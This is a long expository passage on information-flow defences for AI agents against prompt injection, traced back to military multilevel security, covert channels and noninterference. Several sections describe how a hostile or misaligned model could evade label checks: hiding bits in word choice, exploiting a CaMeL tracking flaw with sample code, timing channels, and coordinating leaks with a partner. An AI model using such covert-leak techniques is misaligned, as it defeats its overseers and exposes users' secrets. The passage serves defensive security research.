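Hiding fails when the agent's next step depends on the hidden text. In Costa and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The agent can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, and then read the answer. FIDES records in the label that the answer can only be yes or no. A policy may accept such an answer where it would refuse a whole Untrusted sentence, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. The quarantined model then puts the date and participants into another variable for the calendar tool.

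The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, prevents High data from flowing directly into a Low output, but an observer might still infer something about that data from which calls the agent makes and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would come close to forbidding any call that might write Low data after any call that might read High data.

### Fixing the plan first, or watching the effects

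A FIDES agent decides one step at a time, whereas CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) settles the whole plan before reading anything an outsider could have written. A planning model turns the user's request into a program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values but can't change the program. As Girrens and Wang explain in *SPA* (2026), each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy about those records. This allows finer distinctions than a lattice of labels, but someone has to write every tool's policy correctly.

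Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, returns to a single rule for everything. The planner writes a plan out of six kinds of step, and SPA checks all of it before running any of it. Writing C for confidentiality and I for integrity, data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(s) ≥ I(d).

The first condition is Bell-LaPadula's and the second is Biba's. The check also covers decisions. If a plan pays a bill only when a web page contains a certain phrase, the payment counts as depending on the page. SPA rejects an unsafe plan without asking for another, so the planner can't keep adjusting a bad plan until it passes. Labels persist between requests, so an invoice the agent read on Monday is still Untrusted when the user asks the agent to pay it on Tuesday. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) likewise makes Bell-LaPadula the main rule of an assistant for regulated industries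 such as health care and finance.

Checking in advance works less well for a command line, where one short command can start several other programs whose behavior nobody can reliably predict. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), four of whom had worked on FIDES, built Flowsh, a shell that observes commands as they run. It confines each command to a sandbox, records every file the command opens and passes its network traffic through a monitored proxy. The command's label rises as it reads, much as an Adept-50 job's mark did.

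Flowsh holds changes to files in a temporary layer and checks them when the command finishes. It has to check network requests before sending them, because it cannot take them back. Anything that fails the check goes to the user for approval. For network requests, Kim and colleagues used the relaxed test, which allows a request if the command's label is Trusted or if the destination is allowed to read the data.

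### Blocked attacks and lost tasks

Most of the published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack chat, with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. The "without" baseline is an ordinary undefended agent for FIDES and CaMeL, the same system with its label checks turned off for SPA and ELBA, and a sandbox that permits everything for Flowsh.

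| System | Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with checks | Tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152; 0 | 70–99%; 41–59%, depending on the setting |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | no figure; 0 | 84%; 77% (under attack) |
| SPA | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.4%; 0% | 53%; 29% |
| Flowsh | 17 office tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol | 100%; 0% | 94%; 59% |
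| ELBA | AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Opus 4.7 | 42%; 0% | 71%; 48% (under attack) |

The security results are the same in every row, and the last column shows the accompanying loss in task completion. Some of FIDES's loss comes from the model's poor handling of variables. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when it used OpenAI's o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o, with the policy checks off. Better models are unlikely to reduce other losses, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity test is designed to prevent.

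The benchmark tests confidentiality less thoroughly than integrity. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues hid data only when it was labeled Untrusted. They relied on the policy checks for confidentiality and did not use the yes-or-no answers.

In SPA, fixing the plan first provided nearly all of the protection. Without the label checks, only four of 949 attacks succeeded. The checks stopped those four but also rejected about half of all plans. That seems like too many rejections for so little added protection, although Girrens and Wang concede that these attacks barely cover the delayed kind, in which planted text stays in storage until a later request.

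In the results Narisetty and colleagues report, CaMeL's loss was small, but it processed nearly three times the usual amount of text. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), however, found in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Zhou and colleagues report that ELBA completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies.

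Flowsh's agent completed all 18 runs that used only Trusted data and all six that combined Untrusted with Low data, but only six of the 27 that involved both Untrusted and High data. Those 27 runs resemble the engineer's request, and tasks like them are probably a large part of what people want agents for.

Approvals recover much of the loss. With a simulated user who approved every harmless action and refused every attack, Flowsh completed 88% of the runs and needed 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for a sandbox that required approval for every action it couldn't confirm was safe. Real users are less careful, and Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of the requests they see.

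A zero in the security column is weak evidence if it comes from a fixed list of attacks, because an unprotected agent may also score zero. Zhou and colleagues tested four recent models on the 105 Slack attacks without any policy, and every model resisted every attack. Zhou's and Kim's groups therefore simulated the worst case, in which the attacker fully controls the model's behaviour once planted text reaches it. The Flowsh and ELBA rows come from those tests and are better evidence than the other rows, because their results do not depend on the model being hard to fool.

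### A deceived model and a hostile one

All of this work mainly concerns a model that would serve its user if an outsider did not mislead it. The outsider can mislead the model without planting a command. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who gives an agent a shared page of true and false records about someone and asks it to clean up the page. The entries that the agent refuses to delete reveal which records are true. Their defence, FLOWSEAL, runs outside the model and checks every write and share. It cut the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5% against another of their attacks, which disguised the request for secrets as joint work on a document. FLOWSEAL too assumes that the agent would not leak anything intentionally.

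The other systems make similar assumptions:

- **FIDES** and **Flowsh** treat the model, the user and the descriptions of the tools as honest.
- **SPA** allows for malicious tools but relies on the user's request and the operator's configuration, and it explicitly leaves out failures of alignment.
- **CaMeL** relies on the user's request, and its attacker does not control the model itself.
- **ELBA** relies on the compiler, the library that tracks labels and the developer's own code. It does not assume that the model writes safe programs, but the model starts with the user's full privileges and loses them only by reading untrusted data.

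A hostile model, whether misaligned or sabotaged in training, breaks these assumptions. The worst-case tests come close to simulating one, but in those tests the attacker takes over when planted text arrives, which is also when the label becomes Untrusted. A hostile model can act while everything in its context window is still Trusted, because its aims come from training and no label records them.

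In the engineer's example, this matters at step 3, where the agent has read only the design file and its window is therefore Trusted and High. Under the relaxed test, the system will let a hostile model request a web address that contains the design. Costa and colleagues reason that a release from a Trusted window can be assumed to be intentional, but when the model is hostile, the intention is not the user's.

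Kim and colleagues recognise the problem. An operator who worries about the model itself can remove the exception for Trusted data, and Flowsh then blocks High data from going to a Low destination unless a person approves. They expect this to require more approvals and reduce what the agent can do unattended, but they did not measure either. Fifteen of their runs used only Trusted data, some of it High, and all fifteen succeeded without approvals. Under the stricter policy, at least some of those runs might need approval.

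Under the strict secrecy test, the guarantee holds even if the model is hostile, for the same reason that the star property stopped Harry's text editor. The tools and the configuration set the label based on what has entered the context window, so the model's reasons for sending the data make no difference. SPA applies the strict test to every plan, so a hostile planner could not write a plan that sends a High file to a Low destination, as long as the labels and the tool policies are correct.

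The code that tracks labels must also withstand programs written to defeat it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking does not. The following program, based on a classic example from the 1970s, reveals whether a secret bank balance is above some threshold:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider)
```

CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program executes an assignment to it under a secret condition. If the balance is above the threshold, the third line changes `tmp` and makes it High. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays True and Low, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the threshold, `tmp` stays True and Low, the fourth line sets `rich` to False, and no email goes out. The outsider can therefore tell whether the balance is above the threshold from whether the email is sent.

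An outsider would have trouble getting CaMeL to run this program, because the planning model never reads the outsider's text, but a hostile planning model could write it itself. Garby and colleagues designed a small language in which such tricks fail, and proved that they fail in every program, including programs that a model generates. The proof does not cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes.

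FIDES's yes-or-no answers have a similar weakness. The join of two yes-or-no labels is another yes-or-no label. A hostile model could therefore learn eight bits by asking eight questions, and the label would still indicate an answer too small to matter. This is tolerable when the model asking the questions is honest and the danger is an instruction hidden in one answer.

The integrity guarantees fare worst. In FIDES, the label of a model's reply is the join of the labels of what the model received:

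λ(reply) = λ(window) ⊕ λ(tool descriptions).

The model itself contributes nothing, which is reasonable if it is honest. An operator who suspects the model should add a term for it:

λ(reply) = λ(window) ⊕ λ(tool descriptions) ⊕ λ(model).

Labeling the model Untrusted and Low leaves the secrecy part of every reply's label unchanged but makes every reply Untrusted. Every action with real consequences then fails the integrity test and needs a person's approval. Leaving the model's label out lets the agent work but gives no protection against the model. For instance, in SPA, values that the planner writes into a plan take the label of the user's request. A hostile planner could make up an account number for a payment, and SPA would treat it as though the user had typed it.

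## Leaks through channels the rules do not cover

The Bell-LaPadula rules stop Harry's text editor only from leaking information by reading and writing labelled objects. But a program running at High can also fill a disk, hold a file open or slow the machine down, and a program running at Low may be able to detect this, even though none of it counts as writing to a Low file. Engineers call a route that passes information through something not meant for communication a covert channel. Label checks on AI agents have the same limit, because they govern only the flows that the system labels.

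### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, which Lampson calls a service. The service might calculate taxes from the customer's accounts. Designers already knew how to keep it away from the customer's other files, but it could still do its work badly or leak the accounts to its owner. Bad work produces wrong answers that the customer may notice, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run any program so that it cannot leak.

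Some routes are easy to find. The service could remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory or send the owner a message. An operating system can block all of these. The bill is harder to block, because the service calculates it and the owner has to see it. If any charge from $10.00 to $10.99 would look reasonable, the service can put two digits of the customer's card number in the cents of each bill and reveal all 16 digits in eight bills.

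Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To reduce it to zero, the customer must write the bill. Companies buy goods in much this way. The seller publishes its prices, the buyer works out the total and sends a purchase order, and the seller accepts or rejects it. The seller's side must decide before the service sees the data, since a later refusal could carry information. Lampson called this principle masking, meaning that the customer determines everything the program puts into a channel an outsider can observe.

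Masking can also close covert channels if the operating system forces the program to behave as the customer specified, for instance by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson expected this to be inefficient. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding approach of limiting how much information the channels could carry. Military engineers mostly took this second approach.

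### A storage channel and a timing channel

The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* divides covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one program changes something the computer stores and another detects the change. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the machine to change another program's response times.

Lampson gives an example of a storage channel that uses file locks, which prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A High program may read Low files, so it may open one and thereby lock it. A Low program that tries to open the same file for writing gets an error. Two cooperating programs can send a stream of bits with three Low files, called data, sendclock and receiveclock:

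1. To send a 1, the High program opens data. To send a 0, it leaves data closed. It then opens sendclock.
2. The Low program keeps trying to open sendclock. An error means that a bit is ready, so it tries data. An error there means 1, and success means 0.
3. The Low program opens receiveclock to confirm that it has the bit.
4. The High program tries receiveclock, gets an error and closes sendclock.
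5. The Low program notices that sendclock is free and closes receiveclock. Both programs are ready for the next bit.

The High program never writes to any of the files, and the mandatory rules permit every access. The system can close this channel by giving the High program a private copy of any file that someone else wants to write. But designers must first find every such channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes another channel, in which a High process either fills the last free space on a shared disk or leaves it free, and a Low process checks whether the disk is full. Millen (1987) points out that even the error messages that deny access to a file reveal information.

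To create a timing channel, the High program can vary the load on the processor. The two programs agree on one-second intervals. During each interval, the High program calculates as hard as it can to send a 1 or does nothing to send a 0. The Low program repeats a short calculation and counts how many times it finishes. A low count means 1. Other people's programs also affect the count, so some bits will arrive wrong, but the sender can add redundancy until the message gets through. Lampson notes that this works with any nonzero effect on the system, however small, although the channel may be very slow. On a modern processor, a program can send tens of bits per second by changing the clock frequency of the core it runs on.

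### Noninterference

A list of forbidden operations will be incomplete if nobody can list every channel. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, instead defined a condition called noninterference, which requires that nothing High users do affects what Low users see.

The definition treats the computer as a machine that receives commands from users and shows each user some output. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let w′ be the same sequence with every High user's commands deleted. High does not interfere with Low if, for every sequence w and every Low user u,

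output(u, w) = output(u, w′).

In other words, the Low user's screen must look exactly as it would if no High user had ever touched the machine.

The file-lock channel fails this test. Let w be two commands, in which a High program opens data and then a Low program tries to open it and gets an error. In w′ the High command is removed, so the Low program succeeds. The outputs differ, so the definition excludes this channel without anyone having had to anticipate file locks.

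Noninterference is much stricter than the Bell-LaPadula rules, and it can require odd behaviour. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, the commands that create and change a file must not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always report to that user that it doesn't exist. Suppose a High user has created a file called "agents" and a Low user tries to create one with the same name. A refusal would reveal the High file, so the system has to accept two files with one name. Databases have a similar problem. If a ship carries a secret cargo of missiles, American practice is to show Low users a cover story, such as a cargo of engine spares. British systems show "classified", which is easier to build but reveals that something is being hidden.

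Noninterference rules out leaks only through channels that the model of the machine includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function contains everything the system tells a user. If a designer's model records what appears on the screen but not when, a system can satisfy noninterference and still have a timing channel. Their definition does not cover secrets that a user can infer by combining information they are entitled to see. But the definition also forbids some fairly safe behavior. If High users send encrypted messages over a network that Low users can watch, the Low users see that messages exist, which is interference even if they can't read them.

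SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits noninterference with giving military multilevel security its formal basis. Complete systems rarely achieve noninterference, because their users share processors, disks and networks. DST Group, an Australian defence research body, agrees that nobody can fully eliminate covert channels without significant operational drawbacks. Evaluators therefore had to decide how much leakage to accept.

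### How fast a leak may be

The Orange Book is part of the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), a set of standards that remained official until 2000. Its guideline accepts that slow covert channels are "deeply ingrained in the system design" of any multilevel computer and that closing them would slow the computer for everyone. The guideline sets three thresholds, which the table applies to two secrets: a 256-bit encryption key and a 100-megabyte satellite image (800 million bits).

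| Rate of the channel | What the guideline advises | Time to leak the key | Time to leak the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high", and secure systems should not contain it | 2.6 seconds | 93 days |
| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 25 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit the use of anything faster, wherever possible | 43 minutes | about 250 years |

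The highest threshold was based on the speed of terminals at the time. Many ran at about 100 bits per second, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak secrets as fast as a terminal could display them. The thresholds do not depend on the size of the secret. A limit of 1 bit per second protects the image for as long as anyone is likely to care about it, but the key can leak in a few minutes. This is one reason armed forces and banks keep their keys in special hardware that ordinary programs cannot read.

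### Acknowledgements and the NRL Pump

The mandatory rules allow data to move from Low to High, but even this creates a covert channel if the sender needs to know that the data arrived. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives the example of a payroll system in which employees' hours are Low and their pay is High. Each week, a Low program resets the hours to zero, which it should do only after the High program has read them. If it waits for High to reply "done", High can send Low information by choosing when to reply. Without a reply, the Low program has to guess when to reset the hours, and it may erase them before employees have been paid.

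A data diode, which lets data through in one direction only, prevents the leak by blocking every reply from High, but this also makes the connection unreliable.

The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) developed a compromise. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) first calculates how much information ordinary acknowledgements can leak. If messages from Low wait in a buffer until High collects them, and Low gets an acknowledgement when each message enters the buffer, a Trojan horse at High can stop collecting until the buffer is full. Each new message then has to wait for High to remove an old one, so the Trojan horse controls the time of every acknowledgement. It can send a 0 by letting an acknowledgement through after the shortest possible delay, θ, and a 1 by holding it until 2θ.

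Let N(k) be the number of different messages that High can send in time k. The last symbol took either θ or 2θ, so

N(k) = N(k − θ) + N(k − 2θ).

This rule produces the Fibonacci numbers, so N grows by a factor of about 1.618 every θ. The channel's capacity, the most information it can carry per unit of time in the long run, is log₂(1.618)/θ, or about 0.69/θ bits. Using more than two different delays raises the limit to 1/θ. If θ is 10 milliseconds, two delays give 69 bits per second and many delays give up to 100.

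The Pump is a trusted device between Low and High. It stores Low's messages, passes them to High and sends Low the acknowledgements itself, so that nothing High writes reaches Low. It also delays each acknowledgement by a random amount, with the average delay set by a moving average of High's recent response times.

This makes signalling difficult. The randomness blurs each delay, and because the delay has no fixed maximum, High cannot send a clear signal by waiting longer than any random delay could last. If High slows down to fill the buffer, the average rises and the Pump slows Low down too. If the average covers m responses, one strategy is for High to respond quickly m times, pause for mθ to try to fill the buffer, and then send a symbol. Each symbol takes at least (2m + 1)θ, which is about two seconds if m is 100 and θ is 10 milliseconds. The Pump barely slows honest users, because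 Low gets its acknowledgements at about the rate at which High can accept messages anyway.

Kang and Moskowitz conclude that a buffer with room for n messages reduces the worst-case capacity by a factor of n. In the example, a 100-message buffer would lower the limit from 100 bits per second to 1, the Orange Book's acceptable rate. The argument is not a complete proof, because High could also signal by changing the average itself. Kang and Moskowitz judge that the bound still holds for that strategy, but they do not prove it because a full analysis would have been very complicated.

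As hardware became cheaper, armed forces increasingly gave each level its own network and connected the networks with such devices, which let them use ordinary computers on each side. The same arrangement would confine a hostile AI model quite well, but it would also make the model less useful. An agent on the High side of a diode could read any web page that someone had sent up to it, but it could not request one, because the request would have to travel down.

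### When a few bits are enough

Capacity is an average over a long time, so it may be a poor measure of a channel's ability to leak a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that sends its first bit in 1 clock tick, its second in 2 ticks and its third in 4, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero as n grows, and the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. In addition to capacity, they proposed judging channels by a "small message criterion", which considers how long a damaging message would be and how accurately it would arrive.

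This matters a great deal for AI models because their main output is text. In Lampson's terms, a model's reply is a legitimate channel like the bill, but it can carry far more hidden information. A model that can choose between two equally natural wordings at 256 points in a long document can hide a 256-bit encryption key there. The Orange Book's thresholds would not catch a slower leak. An agent that sends one email an hour and hides one bit in each leaks 0.0003 bits per second, hundreds of times below the guideline's threshold for auditing.

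Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that even such tiny leaks can cause serious harm when the sender can choose what to leak. The paper replaces the service and its owner in Lampson's example with learned agents that can reason. Suppose the customer's records contain thousands of facts, and the bill has room for one bit. Unlike an ordinary program, a reasoning agent can work out which yes-or-no fact would damage the customer most, such as whether they are likely to default on a loan, and use the bit to leak it.

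The owner must know which question the bit answers. The agents could have agreed on this beforehand, but Schroeder de Witt thinks they may not need to. People who cannot communicate often coordinate by picking the option that stands out, as when two friends who have lost each other in a city both go to the main station. If one fact in the records stands out, both agents may choose it independently, and the bit only has to carry the answer. Even a correct bound on the number of bits then does not limit the harm.

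On this account, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three further conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is before getting the message. For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p, it is

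H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit, while a diagnosis that one person in a hundred has carries only 0.08 bits. Ordinary limits on capacity easily meet the entropy condition for large secrets like the satellite image, where the harm is spread over millions of bits, but meeting it for a diagnosis means nearly removing the channel.

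Even meeting this condition may not be enough. Suppose a sender signals whenever an applicant has the diagnosis, and the operator's defences block nine signals out of ten but never create a false one. The channel's capacity is about 0.055 bits per applicant, which meets the condition because it is below 0.08. But every signal that gets through identifies a sick person with certainty. Among 10,000 applicants, about 100 have the diagnosis, and the channel exposes about ten of them. Designers should use the stricter version that Schroeder de Witt gives elsewhere, which requires that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact. They must also count all the bits that could leak while the secret still matters, because a channel of 1 bit per second carries 3,600 bits in an hour.

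The contrast with ordinary programs is weaker than it looks. A bug doesn't select facts by their value, but multilevel security was designed on the assumption that an enemy had written the program. Harry could write his editor to search for encryption keys and send those first. The Trojan-horse assumption therefore always allowed for a strategic sender, and Moskowitz and Kang had warned about short secrets three decades earlier. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers who measure information leaks already weigh them by their value to an attacker. The remaining difference is that Harry had to decide in advance what his editor should look for, guessing what Dick's files would contain, whereas a model can read the files first and then select what to send.

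It is less clear how often two agents would settle on the same fact without prior arrangement. Schroeder de Witt reports no experiment, but cites studies in which language models converged on the same conventions in coordination games. The paper also cites preliminary work suggesting that reliable coordination depends on shared material and repeated contact. A misaligned model gains nothing by sending a bit if it has no partner expecting one. Prompt injection removes this obstacle, since an outsider who plants the text can also specify what the signal means.

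Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers should limit what a leaked bit can lead to, and admits that nobody yet has good tools for controlling what agents know in common. For many secrets, designers can withhold access, as armed forces and banks do with their keys, because a model cannot leak a fact it has never had access to.

### Secrets in harmless replies

A model's replies can leak a secret even if the model is neither hostile nor deceived. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a random number in the context windows of eight commercial models and told the models never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then gave the models ordinary, unrelated tasks and trained a program, called a decoder, to guess the number from the replies. The decoder used only the text that any customer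 would see.

The decoder recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, it recovered the exact number 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% for a random guess. For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, it did no better than chance at four digits or more, although both leaked some information about shorter numbers.

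These are the best results for each model across many kinds of task and several decoders, and each is based on about 100 secrets. The observer also needs to know the number's length and to have practised on the same model. Under those conditions the leak is large, and a reviewer reading the replies would find nothing wrong with them.

None of the models was trying to send anything. Fairoze and colleagues think the leak comes from the effort to keep the secret. A person told never to say "47" may avoid it even when asked for random numbers, and a patient listener could notice that it was missing. The models that avoided the protected number most also tended to leak most, with a correlation of 0.95 across the eight models, but the correlation comes mainly from the difference between the leaky models and the two resistant ones, which barely avoided the number. For Claude Opus 4.6, a long and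 emphatic instruction to protect the number made it much easier to recover than a short one. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked regardless of the wording.

The leak extended beyond numbers. In another experiment, a decoder used Claude Opus 4.6's replies to routine tasks to judge whether certain personal facts about the user, such as a health condition, were in the context window. The decoder's rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 for a model that simply looked for the fact in the text. The test used only one user's profile.

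The number experiments also raise a problem for Schroeder de Witt's condition that the sender is not strategic. When Fairoze and colleagues put several numbers of the same length in the context window, the decoder could recover the protected number but did no better than chance on the others. The instruction to protect that number had singled it out, so the leak was concentrated on the most sensitive item even though the model had no strategy. An operator therefore cannot assume that an honest model leaks only random fragments.

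The results are mainly evidence about the channel. If an observer can recover four digits from a model that is trying to keep them secret, a model that wanted to help the observer could presumably leak more. The results are not evidence that these models would leak on purpose, or that two models could coordinate.

Fairoze and colleagues say that a defence must make the model's replies nearly independent of the secret. This is noninterference applied to a system that chooses its words at random, where the probability of each reply should be the same whatever the secret is. For short numbers, developers might train a model to produce the protected number exactly as often as any other, but nobody knows how to list everything the replies would have to be independent of when the secret is in ordinary language.

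If the secret is kept out of the context window, the text of the reply does not depend on it. Agent designs do this when they store data in a variable that the model cannot read. If the model needs the secret, a strict label check still prevents the leak from reaching outsiders, because it marks every reply from that window as High. The check also holds back harmless replies until someone with the authority to release them does so.

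## Who may release information to a lower level

Military systems could not keep everything High, since intelligence is of little use if it never reaches the soldiers who need it. Their designers therefore added trusted subjects, programs that are allowed to break the mandatory rules. Later they also added guards, devices that check what passes between networks of different levels, and sometimes had a human officer approve each release.

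Some exceptions were mundane. Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) gives the example of a spooler, the program that queues files for a printer. It has to read files of every level, so it runs at the highest. Users want to track their own jobs, so the queued copies keep their owners' levels. But then the spooler can't delete a Low copy after printing it, because deleting a file counts as writing to it. Either the used copies pile up or the designers exempt the spooler from the star property.

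### The analyst's word processor

The case is harder for an intelligence analyst who has to cut a Top Secret document down to a Secret report for commanders in the field. The report must tell them what they need to know without revealing the source. Her word processor can open the document only if she runs it at Top Secret, but then it can't save anything at Secret.

The classic solution was to make the word processor a trusted subject that may read at Top Secret and write at Secret. The analyst deletes the sensitive passages and saves the rest at Secret. This choice is uncomfortable because the 1972 Air Force report had used a text editor as its ideal example of a Trojan horse.

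The Bell-LaPadula model can't show whether the word processor is safe. It represents subjects, objects, labels and kinds of access, but not what a file contains. A legitimate word processor saves the edited report, while a Trojan horse saves the whole original. In both cases the model represents a Top Secret subject writing to a Secret object, which the star property forbids and the exemption permits.

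Someone would have to verify properties specific to word processors. For example, the saved file should contain only the text on the analyst's screen, and the undo history should not retain deleted paragraphs. Rushby complains that the formal models of the time gave no general account of such properties: "we do not know what it is that we have to prove". Until someone supplies one, Rushby sees no real justification for calling a system with trusted subjects verified.

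Boebert and Kain (1985), in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies*, list three ways in which designers justified letting a subject write down:

- It moves only a trivial amount of information.
- The system records each movement, so that auditors can detect abuse.
- An authorised user starts the movement.

The word processor relies mainly on the analyst's authority. Her command shows that she wanted to release something, but it doesn't show that the program released only what she chose. Boebert and Kain add that the exemption belongs to the subject, not to a particular program, so designers must also prove that no hostile program can run in place of the intended one.

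Designers could at least narrow the exemption. Williams (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, describes systems that give a subject two labels, r and w. The subject may read only objects labeled at or below r and write only to objects labeled at or above w. If the two labels are equal, these are the ordinary Bell-LaPadula rules. The analyst's word processor would have r = Top Secret and w = Secret, so a Trojan horse inside it could not write to an Unclassified file. Williams also warns that a security model that leaves out the exempt subjects may no longer describe the policy the system enforces.

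Another design avoids exempting the word processor. *Security Policies*, by Ross Anderson, Frank Stajano and Jong-Hyeon Lee, describes workstations that show Top Secret data in one window and a Secret report in another. An analyst can paste from the Secret window into the Top Secret one, but not the other way. To move information down, she has to read it and retype it herself.

### Guards between networks

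Once organisations gave each level its own network, they used guards to control release between levels. Rushby describes an early one, the ACCAT Guard, which connected a High system to a Low one. Messages from Low passed freely. The guard displayed each message from High to a human Security Watch Officer, who decided whether to release it. The guard's operating system kernel allowed only upward flow, so the builders needed trusted subjects to bypass this rule, and verifying them took far more resources than planned. Rushby doubts that the kernel contributed much to the guard's security. The 2008 post *Security Anti-Pattern* is harsher, arguing that exempting a guard's programs from the Bell-LaPadula policy makes the policy irrelevant, and that the policy is meaningless between two coalition partners because neither is higher than the other.

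Later guards automated some of the checks. *Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard* (Smith, 1994) describes one that let people on a Secret network exchange unclassified email with people outside. Each site chose its own filters. A filter could check that the sender and recipient were on an approved list, that the author had typed a classification label into the message, that attachments were of a permitted type, or that the message carried a valid digital signature. Checking signatures raised the average delivery time from 35 to 44 seconds.

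These filters check only for evidence that an authorised person has judged whether the text contains a secret. Smith wants each release to depend on that person's "witting act", but acknowledges that the evidence usually comes from ordinary commercial computers. A Trojan horse on the author's computer might add the label itself, or change the text before the author signs it.

Other guards do examine content. In *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* (2012), Heckman, Schell and Reed mention both searches for "dirty words" and programs that turn sensitive data into a releasable summary. For example, the US government can publish census totals soon after the count but must withhold individual returns for 72 years. The paper notes that such releases often need a human reviewer as well, because in many cases no algorithm can reliably establish that data contains nothing sensitive.

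### Assured pipelines

Whatever its filters do, a guard needs a guarantee that nothing reaches Low without passing through them. Labels alone can't express this. Suppose High data may flow to a sanitiser, a program that removes secrets, and the sanitiser's output may flow to Low. As labels, this would mean

λ(High) ≤ λ(sanitiser) ≤ λ(Low).

Because dominance is transitive, λ(High) ≤ λ(Low) would follow, and High data could flow directly to Low. Sandhu notes that designers usually treat such cases as exceptions to the lattice, but that a method called type enforcement can express them.

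Boebert and Kain developed type enforcement for a high-security computer project at Honeywell. The system assigns each running program to a domain and each object to a type, and a fixed table lists what each domain may do with each type. The system checks this table after the usual checks on labels and permissions. For ordinary programs, the table check can only take access away.

One example is a printer that must print the classification at the top and bottom of every page. A program called the labeller adds these markings, and an output program sends the result to the printer. The user's own programs may be hostile.

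| Domain | Unlabelled data | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| User's programs | read, write | no access |
| Labeller | read | read, write |
| Output program | no access | read |

A second table controls which domains may call which others. The user's programs can call the labeller, and the labeller can call the output program, but the user's programs can't call the output program. Data can therefore reach the printer only through the labeller. Boebert and Kain call this arrangement an assured pipeline, and its security depends on three properties:

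- Data cannot bypass the labeller.
- Nothing can alter the markings afterwards.
- The labeller marks pages correctly.

If the hardware enforces the table, anyone can confirm from it that no data bypasses the labeller and that the user's programs can't alter the markings. The output program could still alter them, so it needs inspection and testing. Only the labeller needs its code formally proved, and its task is simple. Boebert and Kain point out that earlier projects had generally proved that a labeller worked when called, but not that it would always be called.

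The pipeline becomes a guard when a sanitiser replaces the labeller and a Low network replaces the printer. One stage still has to carry data across the boundary between levels, but that stage is now a program with a single job. Smith's mail guard has this structure. It runs unverified commercial mail software at both ends, and neither copy can read messages across the boundary. Hoffman, Greve and Smith later let administrators choose the filters and their order, as described in *Using Type Enforcement to Assure a Configurable Pipeline*. Current US security controls still include this idea. Cloudaware's *AC-4(28) Information Flow Enforcement* lists a requirement for a "linear content filter pipeline" between security domains.

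A sanitiser is much harder to prove correct than a labeller. The labeller's job, looking up a level and finding the edges of a page, can be specified exactly, but nobody can write an equally exact specification for "contains nothing Secret". Smith therefore claims only that the guard always runs its tests, regardless of how strong they are.

### Cleaning a document before release

A secret may also be in a part of the document that the reviewer can't see. A word-processor file can contain deleted text, comments and the names of earlier editors. A program can hide a million bits in a photograph by changing the shade of each of a million grey pixels by at most one step out of 256, and nobody looking at the picture will notice.

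One remedy, called print-and-fax, converts the document to a bitmap, a grid of dots, and logs the release so that investigators can trace it later. The bitmap keeps only what would show on paper, so deleted text and comments disappear. For photographs, lossy compression removes fine detail and much of the data hidden in it.

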